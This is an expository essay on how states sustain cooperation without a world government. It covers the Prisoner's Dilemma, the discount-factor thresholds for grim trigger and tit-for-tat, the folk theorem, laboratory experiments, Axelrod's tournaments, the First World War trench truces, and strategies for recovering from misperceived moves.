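# Cooperation between states without a world government: reciprocity, the shadow of the future, and unequal power

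## The problem of cooperation without a common government

States have no government above them. No court can compel a state to keep a treaty, and no police force can arrest one that breaks it. Yet states make trade agreements, arms treaties and ceasefires, and keep many of them. Since the early 1980s, political scientists have tried to explain this with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their main explanation is reciprocity, in which a state that expects to deal with another again refrains from cheating because the other would cheat in return.

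Tariffs, which are taxes on imports, illustrate the problem. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod (1984) imagines two industrial countries with barriers against each other's goods. Freer trade would make both better off, but a country that opened its market alone would trade on worse terms than before. Axelrod assumes that each country does better by keeping its barriers, whatever the other does, so both keep them and miss the gains from freer trade.

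The United States and China face a version of this problem. On 9 November 2026, China's tariff commission extended its suspension of a 24 percent additional tariff on American goods for two months but left a 10 percent additional tariff in force, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026). The United States extended its own suspensions, including that of measures against China's maritime industry, as Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*. The Chinese commission noted that the United States meant to replace a set of tariffs that a ruling had invalidated with new ones under a different law, and said it would watch what the Americans did and adjust its countermeasures accordingly. Each side's restraint depends on the other's, and neither has promised much beyond January.

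The same problem arises with weapons, where the stakes are higher. New START, the treaty that capped the strategic nuclear arms of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 and left the two without a bilateral limit for the first time in decades. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. That deal had no backing except how each side expected the other to respond to a violation.

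### Anarchy, harmony and cooperation

Political scientists use the word "anarchy" to mean that states have no common government over them, not that there is disorder. Keohane (1986) observes in *Reciprocity in international relations* that states do not usually fall into the war of all against all that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes expected wherever nobody rules. But no higher authority can enforce agreements between sovereign states, so they have to sustain those agreements themselves.

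Cooperation also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, distinguishes it from harmony, in which the policies each side chooses purely in its own interest happen to serve the other's goals, so neither has to change anything. Cooperation means that the sides adjust their policies to each other because their interests partly conflict. If they don't attempt this, Keohane calls the result discord. Cooperation in this sense need not be friendly, since threats and punishments may help bring it about. It can also harm outsiders, as when firms collude to keep prices high.

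Keohane argues that trade is seldom a case of harmony, even though consumers gain from cheap imports and producers from larger markets. Imports force some industries to shrink, those industries press their government for protection, and protection shifts the burden of adjusting onto foreigners. Governments then negotiate to limit the damage they would otherwise do to each other.

A state defects when it breaks a cooperative arrangement, or declines to join one, to gain at the other side's expense. Examples of defection include raising a tariff in violation of a trade agreement and building missiles that a treaty forbids.

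### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma reduces the tariff problem to two players with two choices each. Axelrod, in a short summary of his book, dates the game to about 1950 and credits it to two scientists at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor questions two accomplices separately. In Keohane's version, each gets thirty days if both keep silent and a year if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the partner does, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days.

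Axelrod replaces the prison terms with points. The table shows the points earned by the state whose choice is in the left-hand column. The same payoffs apply to the other state when the roles are swapped.

| | Other state cooperates | Other state defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3, the reward for mutual cooperation | S = 0, the payoff for cooperating alone |
| **Defect** | T = 5, the temptation to defect alone | P = 1, the punishment for mutual defection |

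In a simple model of a tariff agreement, two states each choose whether to keep their tariffs low, as agreed, or cheat by raising them. If one state complies, the other gets 5 points for cheating and 3 for complying. If one cheats, the other gets 1 point for cheating and none for complying. Each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. Promises made beforehand do not help, because they do not change these payoffs and no government can punish a state that breaks them.

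R must also be larger than the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5). Otherwise, two states could do as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating.

The model's assumptions are in some respects weaker than they seem. The two sides' payoffs need not be equal, or even measurable in the same units; each side only has to rank the four outcomes in the order T, R, P, S. A state also need not be a single calculating actor, and Axelrod grants that a tariff decision may result from bureaucratic politics and shifting coalitions. The model's omissions seem more serious. The basic game leaves out communication between the sides, the influence of third parties, problems in carrying out a decision, and uncertainty about what the other side did last time. All of these matter in real treaties, and the uncertainty matters a great deal in arms control, where a violation may be secret.

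### Other games that states may be playing

Not every conflict is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, compares it with two other games in which cooperation is beneficial but not automatic.

In Stag Hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their places, but any one of them can run off after a rabbit. Each prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so R is now larger than T, and the full order is R > T > P > S. A hunter has no reason to defect out of greed, but he does have a reason to defect out of fear, because he eats nothing if he keeps his place while another runs off.

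In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The payoffs, from best to worst, are T, R, S, P. A collision is the worst result, so a driver who is sure that the other will hold course would rather swerve. Each driver is tempted to hold course in the hope that the other will swerve.

Oye expects cooperation to be harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in either of these. Trust is enough for the hunters to cooperate, but it doesn't help in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a state that is certain the other will cooperate gains most by cheating.

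Whether states face a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how they rank the outcomes, as trade illustrates. Axelrod's two countries are in one only because he assumes that each would most like to keep its own barriers while the other drops them. An economist who thinks that open markets benefit a country even when others stay closed would rank the outcomes differently. If every government held this view, there would be harmony and no need for trade agreements, but Oye remarks that it is more common in economics faculties than in trade ministries. A believer in national self-sufficiency, on the other hand, prefers mutual protection to mutual openness. Oye calls this situation Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so no agreement can leave both better off than mutual defection would.

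Oye therefore repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that observers of a conflict should ask whether the two sides had any common interest before asking why they failed to realize it. The end of New START illustrates the problem. If Washington and Moscow both preferred limits to an arms race, but each feared that the other would cheat, then they failed to cooperate. If either had come to prefer the race, they had no common interest in limits. The treaty's expiry is consistent with both explanations, so deciding between them requires separate evidence about what each government wanted.

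### Playing more than once

So far the two states have met only once, but real states deal with each other repeatedly. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice each round, and each can base its next move on what the other has done. A state that cheats today may gain 2 points, taking 5 instead of 3, but then lose 2 points in every later round because the other state has stopped cooperating.

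Whether that loss deters cheating depends on how much the later rounds count. The discount factor, written δ (Axelrod uses w), is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It is below 1 because people usually care less about a gain the further off it is, and because there is always some chance that the relationship will end before the next round. At a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 30 points today. At 0.5 it is worth only 6. Political scientists call the influence of expected later dealings on what a state does now the shadow of the future, and it grows with δ. How large δ must be to deter cheating depends on the four payoffs.

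Governments differ in how far ahead they look, and the same government can look further ahead at some times than at others. Oye's example is a leader in a final term, who is likely to discount the future more heavily than one running for re-election.

Repetition helps only if the players do not know which round is the last. In a known last round, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Oye does not think this objection matters much for international politics, because governments rarely know when they will deal with another state for the last time. That seems right for trade and most diplomacy, but less obviously so for a contest that one side expects to win outright by some foreseeable date.

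### Where the theory came from

The research programme took shape within about five years. In *The Emergence of Cooperation among Egoists*, Axelrod (1981) treated the problem as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma within a population of self-interested players and proved, among other things, that a small cluster of players who reciprocate can get cooperation started even when everyone else always defects. His 1984 book brought the idea to a wide audience, largely through two computer tournaments, both won by tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move.

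Keohane studied cooperation in the world economy. After 1945 the United States was strong enough to set up and sustain the rules for trade and money, but by the 1980s its lead had shrunk. According to the theory of hegemonic stability, influential at the time, an orderly world economy needs one dominant state, so the rules should have decayed along with American power. Keohane thought the rules could survive its decline. A few large states that watch one another closely can reward and punish each other without a leader, and regimes (the principles, norms, rules and procedures that states accept in one area of their relations) are easier to maintain than to create.

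Keohane aimed the argument at Realists, who expect little cooperation under anarchy, and deliberately started from their own premise that states are rational egoists. If cooperation follows even from that premise, nobody can dismiss the argument as wishful thinking about human nature.

In October 1985 the journal *World Politics* published an issue on the subject, edited by Oye. The issue applied one framework to security and economics, which scholars had mostly studied separately. The subjects of its six case studies included the outbreak of war in 1914, arms races over two centuries, trade wars, the currency conflicts of the 1930s and the rescheduling of government debts. In his introduction, Oye named three conditions that affect whether states cooperate: mutual interest, the shadow of the future, and the number of players.

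States' mutual interest in cooperating depends on the payoffs. Cooperation becomes more likely as the gap widens between the payoffs for mutual cooperation (R) and mutual defection (P), and as the gap narrows between the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator (T) and cooperating with a defector (S). States can sometimes shift the payoffs in this direction themselves. For example, a state that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones has less to gain from a surprise attack, and its rival has less to fear.

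States can also alter the shadow of the future to some extent. Oye, drawing on Axelrod and the economist Thomas Schelling, describes the tactic of dividing one large exchange into many small ones. A single swap of thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil tempts each side to take what the other provides and withhold its own part. If the same deal is spread over a long series of deliveries and payments, each side has something to lose by cheating at any step.

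Cooperation is harder in larger groups. Negotiating and gathering information take more effort, and the group is more likely to include a state that cares little about the future or is too weak at home to carry out a policy of reciprocity. Retaliation is also harder to target. Two states can punish each other directly, but in a group of twenty, a state that answers one cheat by defecting may also hurt the other eighteen and spread the defection it meant to contain. Smaller groups avoid some of these problems but usually gain less from cooperating. A regional trade agreement, for example, is easier to reach than a global one but worth less.

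Oye called the case studies a limited test of these ideas, as any handful of chosen episodes would be. In the journal issue's closing essay, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) argued that the three conditions explain a considerable part of cooperation and discord, but that perceptions always matter and often decide the outcome. They also thought that whether reciprocity succeeds depends on how states link issues and on the institutions within which they negotiate.

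### Retaliation as the only enforcement

In all of this work, the injured side enforces cooperation by retaliating. Axelrod explicitly assumes that neither player can eliminate the other or leave the game. The model still applies to unequal players if each ranks the outcomes in the order that defines a Prisoner's Dilemma. That order can change when one side's retaliation no longer hurts the other. Suppose a strong state still gets 4 points a round after a weak state retaliates, where an equal would get 1. The strong state then prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, which gives it 3 points, and the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Deadlock. A longer future does not help the weak state, because the strong one gains from defection in every round.

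A state may also be able to escape retaliation by changing the game. Oye points out that repetition supports cooperation only if one round leaves the payoffs of later rounds much as they were. Decisions about military budgets roughly meet this condition. But a surprise attack at a time when attackers have the advantage resembles a game played only once, because it changes what both sides can do afterwards.

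Keohane conceded in passing that against "a saint or a patsy, it may pay to be a bully". He meant an opponent who is unwilling to retaliate, but one who is unable to can be exploited in the same way. Reciprocity can explain why states that can hurt each other keep their agreements. It is much less clear what, if anything, would make a state keep an agreement if it had no need to fear retaliation.

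## When future losses outweigh the gain from cheating

How much a state loses by cheating depends on how the other side responds. The harshest response is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other side defects once and then defecting forever. Suppose two states with a tariff agreement both play grim trigger, with the standard payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

A state that keeps the agreement earns R in every round. The next round counts δ times as much as the present one, the round after that δ² times as much, and so on, so the total is

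R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A state that cheats earns T once. The other side then defects in every later round, and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well, so the cheat earns P from then on. Its total is

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement pays at least as well as cheating if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ turns this into R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

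δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard numbers, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, a state earns 6 points whether it complies or cheats. At a δ of 0.9, it earns 30 by complying and 14 by cheating, and at 0.3, it earns about 4.3 by complying and 5.4 by cheating. A state that plans to cheat in a later round faces the same comparison when that round arrives, so the same condition covers cheating at any time.

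The top of the fraction is what the cheat gains in one round. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, the amount the cheat loses in each later round. If mutual defection paid 2 points instead of 1, a tariff war would hurt less and the threshold would rise to 2/3. Each state has to meet the condition with its own payoffs and δ, so an agreement can fail even if only one side finds cheating worthwhile.

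Axelrod (2000) notes in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that no form of conditional cooperation works at a lower δ than grim trigger, because none punishes defection more severely. With these payoffs, any kind of reciprocity therefore needs a δ of at least 0.5.

### Why tit-for-tat needs a longer shadow

Tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move, punishes less, so a state can cheat in another way. It can raise its tariffs this year, lower them next year while the other side's retaliatory tariffs are up, and raise them again once the other side has lowered its own. Its payoffs alternate between T and S, starting with T, so the total is (T + δS)/(1 − δ²).

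Complying is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ², which equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), leaves R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With the standard numbers, δ must be at least 2/3 for tit-for-tat to deter alternating between defection and compliance. At a δ of 0.6, for example, complying is worth 7.5 points and permanent defection only 6.5, but alternating is worth 7.8. Grim trigger would deter cheating at that δ, but tit-for-tat would not. R must also exceed the average of T and S, because otherwise no δ below 1 would make complying better than alternating.

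The only candidates for a state's best response to tit-for-tat are to comply always, to defect always or to alternate. After a defection, the state can cooperate, which gives it S for one round and restores the original position, or defect again, which gives it P and leaves its position unchanged. Either way it ends up in a position it has been in before, and a move that was best there once is best there every time. This leads to Axelrod's general condition that δ must be at least the larger of the two fractions.

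### What goes into the discount factor

The two parts of δ, patience and the chance of a next round, can change separately. A government that values next year's gains at 95 percent of this year's, and sees an 80 percent chance that the arrangement will last until then, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. So a very patient government can still have a low δ if it expects the other state to collapse, or if it expects to lose office and doesn't care what its successors inherit. Oye also counts the risk that the game will change, as it would if a new weapon made retaliation useless.

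How often the two sides deal with each other also matters. If δ is 0.76 from one year to the next, it is about 0.93 from one quarter to the next and only 0.33 over four years. With the standard payoffs and grim trigger, this government would keep an agreement under which the sides act once a year but break one under which they act every four years. Shorter rounds also mean smaller payoffs per round, but this doesn't affect the threshold as long as all four payoffs shrink in proportion. Slow detection of violations makes cooperation harder to sustain, just as infrequent dealings do, because both let a cheat receive T for longer before the other side responds.

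States can deliberately make their dealings more frequent. Oye advises dividing a large exchange into small steps, and gives the example of trading thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil. Suppose we add to this example that each barrel costs the seller $20 to produce and is worth $40 to the buyer, so that each side gains $10 billion at a price of $30 a barrel. If everything changes hands at once, a buyer that takes the oil without paying saves $30 billion and has nothing more to lose from this deal. If they trade in thirty monthly instalments, a buyer that withholds the first payment saves $1 billion but loses its gains from the other twenty-nine, about $9.7 billion before discounting.

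Oye suggests the same approach for arms reductions and withdrawals from disputed territory, where a single large step may be too dangerous for either side to take first.

Splitting the bargain still leaves a problem near the end. When only two instalments remain after the present one, the buyer saves $1 billion by not paying and forfeits less than $0.7 billion. It will pay only if it has something else to lose, such as next year's oil. This is one reason to link issues, which Oye also recommends. For instance, a government that fears a one-time loss from another state's devaluation can threaten to retaliate in trade, where the two will keep dealing with each other.

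### A known last round

If two states know which round will be their last and have no further dealings to lose, both will defect in that round. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Under a tariff agreement that both states know will last exactly ten rounds, each earns 10 points when it could have earned 30 if both had cooperated. The argument holds even if both states care about the future as much as the present.

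This argument requires each side to be certain that the other will reason the same way. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended earlier work by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson on what happens when there is some doubt. Suppose each state thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is committed to grim trigger, and so will cooperate until it is cheated, even in the last round. Cheating with n rounds left then earns at most 5 points now and 1 point in each later round, or n + 4 in all. Cooperating earns 3n if the other side is committed. If it isn't, the worst case is 0 now and 1 point in each later round, or n − 1 in all. Weighted by these probabilities, cooperating is better whenever at least 25 rounds remain. In a game of 100 rounds, two purely self-interested states could therefore cooperate for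 at least the first 76.

So a fixed end date harms cooperation less than backward induction suggests, provided that the end is far off and neither side is quite sure what the other would do. This does not help short agreements, and in the example the states may still stop cooperating some time before the end.

### The folk theorem

States may still fail to cooperate when the future is open-ended and δ is above the threshold. If each state expects the other to defect in every round, neither can gain by cooperating, however large δ is. Permanent defection is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither state gains by departing alone. Fudenberg and Maskin give a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defection in every round is the only equilibrium as long as δ is below one half. At one half, many other equilibria appear, including cooperative ones, but permanent defection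 is still an equilibrium.

Repeated games can have many equilibria, as the folk theorem shows. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published one. If the players value the future enough, any average payoffs they could produce by some combination of moves can arise in an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than its minmax payoff. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1 point, because the worst the other side can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect as well.

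In the simplest version, players may threaten punishments that they would not want to carry out. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that two players can sustain cooperation without such threats, even when they discount the future. After a defection, each side holds the other to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the agreed path. If either departs from the punishment, it starts again, so both prefer to complete it. With three or more players, the proof needs a further condition, roughly that the group can reward one punisher without rewarding everyone equally.

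Some of the resulting equilibria are unfair. Suppose one state keeps its tariffs low every year while the other complies in odd years and cheats in even ones, and both defect permanently if either departs from this pattern. The first state averages 1.5 points a year and the second averages 4. At a δ of 0.9, the first state still does best by complying, because permanent mutual defection would give it only 1 point a year. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that a long future can also make agreement harder to reach, because it gives each side more reason to hold out for the terms it prefers.

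The theorem therefore shows what patient states could sustain, but it is of little use in predicting what they will do. Fudenberg and Maskin later called the theory of repeated games "somewhat disappointing" for this reason. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) quote that passage in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of experiments that appeared in final form in 2018. Dal Bó and Fréchette turned to experiments partly to find out which equilibria people actually reach.

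### Laboratory tests

Researchers can seldom observe a government's δ, let alone vary it. In a laboratory, they can set δ by ending the game after each round with a probability that the players know. The players are individuals who see every move and have small sums at stake, so these experiments test the model's logic more than they test claims about states.

Early experiments found only weak evidence that people cooperate more when another round is more likely. In a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, first-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 percent as the chance of another round went from about 0.1 to 0.9. Their 1983 follow-up found no steady increase. But the subjects played against the experimenter instead of each other, and their pay was not proportional to the points they earned.

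Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tried to correct these faults. His 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played against one another for money over computer terminals, and never met the same partner in more than one game. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. The chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths of the random games. This let Dal Bó separate the effect of open-ended games from the effect of playing more rounds.

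Once the students had some practice, they cooperated about 9 percent of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27 percent when the chance was 1/2 and 38 percent when it was 3/4. In the last round of the fixed four-round games, students behaved much as backward induction predicts: 11 percent cooperated, against 35 percent in the fourth round of the corresponding random games. In the first round, 35 percent cooperated in the fixed games and 46 percent in the random ones. A known end therefore reduced cooperation from the start, but many students still cooperated early on, when strict backward induction predicts that all of them would defect. Most later comparisons by other researchers point the same way, though one that used contributions to a common pool did not find higher contributions when the end was random.

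Dal Bó also tested the threshold. He used two slightly different sets of payoffs. Grim trigger could sustain mutual cooperation at a δ of at least 0.45 with one set and at least 0.54 with the other. At a δ of 0.5, both players cooperated in 19 percent of the rounds with the lower threshold and in 3 percent with the higher one. The students' behaviour changed in the direction the formula predicts, though they presumably did not work it out. Even with the lower threshold, they cooperated far less than the theory allows, which is full cooperation.

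Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. They found that practice changes how often players cooperate by a good deal. The table gives their estimates of the percentage of players who cooperate in the first round of a game, for payoffs like those in the 1978 experiment. The grim-trigger threshold for these payoffs is 1/3.

| | Chance of another round: 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
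|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| **Seventh game** | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| **Fifteenth game** | 20 | 50 | 81 |

Beginners hardly respond to the chance of another round. By the fifteenth game, raising that chance from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation by about 61 percentage points, though fewer of the experiments ran that long, so the last row is based on less data. The early experiments found such a small effect partly because their subjects played each game only once.

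Across all the experiments, 14 percent of players cooperated in the first round of the seventh game when the theory ruled out cooperation as an equilibrium, and 49 percent did when the theory allowed it. Results varied widely between experiments. In one with a δ of 0.875, 86 percent cooperated. In another, with a δ of 0.75, hardly anyone did, although its payoffs were equivalent to T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, which put the threshold at 0.5. A player who cooperated alone in that experiment got the equivalent of −15 points, instead of 0 as in the standard game.

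The grim-trigger threshold does not depend on S, because it applies when the other side is certain to start by cooperating. Real players can't be sure of that. Suppose a player thinks the other will either follow grim trigger or always defect. With the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.75, starting by cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of facing grim trigger is at least 20 percent. If S is −15, the chance has to be at least 80 percent.

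Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore looked at a stricter condition, under which cooperating is the better choice even when the two possibilities are equally likely. This requires a δ of at least (T − R + P − S)/(T − S), which is 0.6 with the standard numbers. In the seventh game, cooperation averaged 56 percent where this condition held and 16 percent where it did not. Cooperation was high only where δ was well above this threshold, so that cooperating made sense even for a player with serious doubts about the other. This standard is probably the more relevant one for a state considering disarmament, because being the only one to comply could be ruinous.

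Those doubts depend partly on experience. A player whose previous partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to open with it in the next game, usually against someone else. In Dal Bó's sessions, students playing with a δ of 0.5 cooperated 38 percent of the time if they had just played games with a δ of 0.75, and 15 percent of the time if they had just played games with no chance of another round.

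## Tit-for-tat and other reciprocal strategies

A state can use the conditions on δ to work out when retaliation can deter cheating, but not how quickly or how hard to retaliate, or when to stop. Axelrod found little help with these questions in earlier research, partly because most laboratory subjects were seeing the game for the first time. So he asked specialists to write computer programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and played the programs against one another.

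### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod's tournament drew fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, most of whom had published on game theory. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random, with the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points, not by matches won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would earn 600 points each in a match, and two that always defected would earn 200 each. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, which came first with an average of 504 points per match.

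The eight programs that never defected first, ignoring the last few rounds, took the top eight places. Axelrod calls such programs "nice". They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. They did well mostly because they earned about 600 points from each other. Grim trigger was one of them but finished near the bottom of the eight, because it never cooperated again after a defection, even with programs that would have stopped defecting once punished.

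One entry, Joss, played tit-for-tat except that it defected a tenth of the time when the other side had just cooperated. In its match with tit-for-tat, Joss's stray defection in the sixth round set off alternating retaliations. After another in round 25, both sides defected for the rest of the match. Joss finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236.

Axelrod published these results and then held a second tournament, with 62 entries from six countries. This time each round had about a 0.35 percent chance of being the last, so no program could plan for a known final round. Only Rapoport entered tit-for-tat, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen.

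Some entrants had concluded from the first tournament that more forgiving strategies would do better. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won that tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th because other entrants had written programs to exploit forgiving opponents. One of these, Tester, opened with a defection. If its opponent didn't retaliate, Tester was soon defecting every other round, which tit for two tats never punishes. But Tester came only 46th, since many of its opponents retaliated.

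Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common with each generation. The one program in the top fifteen that was not nice spread for about 200 generations and then died out because the weak programs it exploited had disappeared. Tit-for-tat was the most common program after 1,000 generations.

Robert Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It doesn't defect first, it retaliates at once, it forgives after a single retaliation, and it is simple enough for other players to recognize and see that cooperation is their best reply. The value of prompt retaliation surprised him because he had thought that one should be slow to anger. He came to believe that delay teaches the other side that it can gain by cheating, and he advised the United States to respond early when the Soviet Union tested the limits of arms treaties, before small violations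 accumulated.

### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod used Tony Ashworth's study of the Western Front in the First World War as a historical example of reciprocity. Between major battles, soldiers often avoided shooting to kill as long as the men opposite did the same. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so each could punish the other for breaking a truce.

Some of the earliest truces seem to have begun at mealtimes. In November 1914, firing paused after dark while both sides fetched rations. These pauses could then spread to other hours and neighbouring sectors. One British soldier wrote that it would be easy to shell the road behind the German trenches, which was crowded with ration wagons, but that the Germans would then stop British rations from arriving.

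Commanders court-martialled several soldiers for open fraternization, so the truces became tacit. Gunners shelled the same spot at the same time each evening, which looked like aggression to headquarters and let the enemy keep out of the way. Both sides also showed that they were holding back by choice. German snipers, for example, demonstrated their aim by firing at cottage walls until they had cut a hole. Soldiers often retaliated more harshly than tit-for-tat would, returning two or three shots for one.

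The truces broke down when headquarters began ordering raids on enemy trenches by parties of ten to two hundred men. Soldiers could fake patrols, and one unit kept a coil of German wire so it could send pieces to headquarters as proof, but raids were impossible to fake because they produced either prisoners or casualties. Each raid provoked another in revenge, and the battalions were no longer free to stop.

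The truces between opposing battalions are good evidence that enemies can cooperate without trust or a formal agreement, but they are weaker evidence about states. The high commands, which represented the states much more closely than the battalions did, wanted the truces to end. The Allies in particular expected to win a war of attrition, and Axelrod himself describes the war at the national level as close to a zero-sum game, in which one side's losses are the other's gains.

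*Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (Gowa, 1986), a review of Axelrod's book, compares the trench truces with arms races. Gowa suggests that in both cases the outcome may depend on something other than relations between the two sides. If domestic demand for weapons is strong enough, the rivals are in Deadlock, and reciprocity can't help. She also draws on Ashworth's finding that informal ties between soldiers, including ties across the lines, affected whether they fought. In an example from Axelrod's own account, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologize for a salvo and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod takes this to mean that cooperation had changed the soldiers' payoffs, because they had begun to care about each other. Governments may not develop such feelings.

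Gowa's other main doubt concerns relative gains. A state that fears a rival may care about limiting the rival's gains as well as increasing its own. Suppose it subtracts half of the rival's points from its own score. The payoffs become T = 5, R = 1.5, P = 0.5 and S = −2.5, and the δ that grim trigger needs rises from 0.5 to about 0.78. If the state subtracts all of the rival's points, so that it cares only about the gap between their scores, no δ below 1 is enough.

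### Errors and forgiveness

The programs in the tournaments had accurate information about each other's moves, but governments sometimes misread each other's actions. Tit-for-tat works badly when this happens, for example if states A and B both play tit-for-tat and have been cooperating, and B mistakes A's compliance for a violation.

| Round | State A | State B | Points for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
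| **1** | Cooperates, but B sees a defection | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| **2** | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| **3** | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| **4** | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

The states keep taking turns punishing each other, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3, until one makes another mistake. If one overlooks a defection, they return to cooperation. If one again sees a defection that did not happen, both defect in every round until the next error.

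If the two kinds of mistake are equally likely, the states will in the long run spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. That averages 2.25 points, the same as if each state chose its moves by tossing a coin. Making errors rarer lengthens each phase but does not change this average.

Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misperceive any given move. Tit-for-tat still won, mainly because many of the other programs were even less forgiving. Other strategies have won later tournaments, including one that Jonathan Bendor and colleagues ran in 1991 to study such errors.

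One remedy is to let some defections go unpunished. Axelrod suggested returning "nine-tenths of a tit for a tat". Generous tit-for-tat similarly cooperates after a defection with a fixed probability, x. A misread move then leads to an average of nine retaliations before cooperation resumes if x is a tenth, and two if x is a third.

A state that forgives too readily invites cheating. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability x. If the future counts almost as much as the present (δ close to 1), a state that always defects against it averages 1 + 4x points a round, which is no better than the 3 points from steady cooperation as long as x is at most a half. A state that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 points in one round and an average of 3x in the next, which is no better than steady cooperation if x is at most a third. A third is therefore the most forgiveness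 that is safe with the standard payoffs. This limit falls as δ falls and reaches zero at δ = 2/3, where even strict tit-for-tat only just deters cheating.

Win-stay, lose-shift is another remedy. A player using it repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes its move after earning 1 or 0. When B defects by mistake, it earns 5 points, so it defects again. A earned nothing, so it switches to defection. Both then earn 1 point and switch back to cooperation, which ends the dispute after two rounds.

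Nowak and Sigmund reported in 1993 that win-stay, lose-shift outperformed tit-for-tat. But it is poor at deterring permanent defection because it cooperates again after every round of mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, a permanent defector alternates between 5 points and 1. That averages 3, the same as steady cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so defecting is profitable at any discount factor δ below 1. The strategy can deter permanent defection only if mutual cooperation yields more than the average of T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and P, the payoff for mutual defection. Also, once it defects against a partner that never retaliates, it keeps defecting.

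All of this assumes that both sides move at the same time. States more often take turns, as when one raises a tariff and the other decides how to respond. When moves alternate, a single misread move between two tit-for-tat players leads to unbroken mutual defection, because each side copies the other's latest defection. Generous tit-for-tat still recovers from such an error, but win-stay, lose-shift does little better than tit-for-tat, settling into a cycle of two defections and one cooperative move.

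Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, studied turn-taking between players whose conduct also changes their shared environment, as when herders overgraze a pasture. Moving in turn generally reduced cooperation in their study. However, when the environmental damage from defection exceeded what a player gave up by cooperating, any strategy that sustained mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium.

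### How far the tournament results generalize

Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. It defects only after the other side has, and never more often, so it either ties or finishes one unanswered defection behind. With the standard payoffs, that defection puts it 5 points behind, as in the match with Joss. A 5-point gap hardly matters over 200 rounds, but it would matter a great deal if the unanswered defection were a surprise attack.

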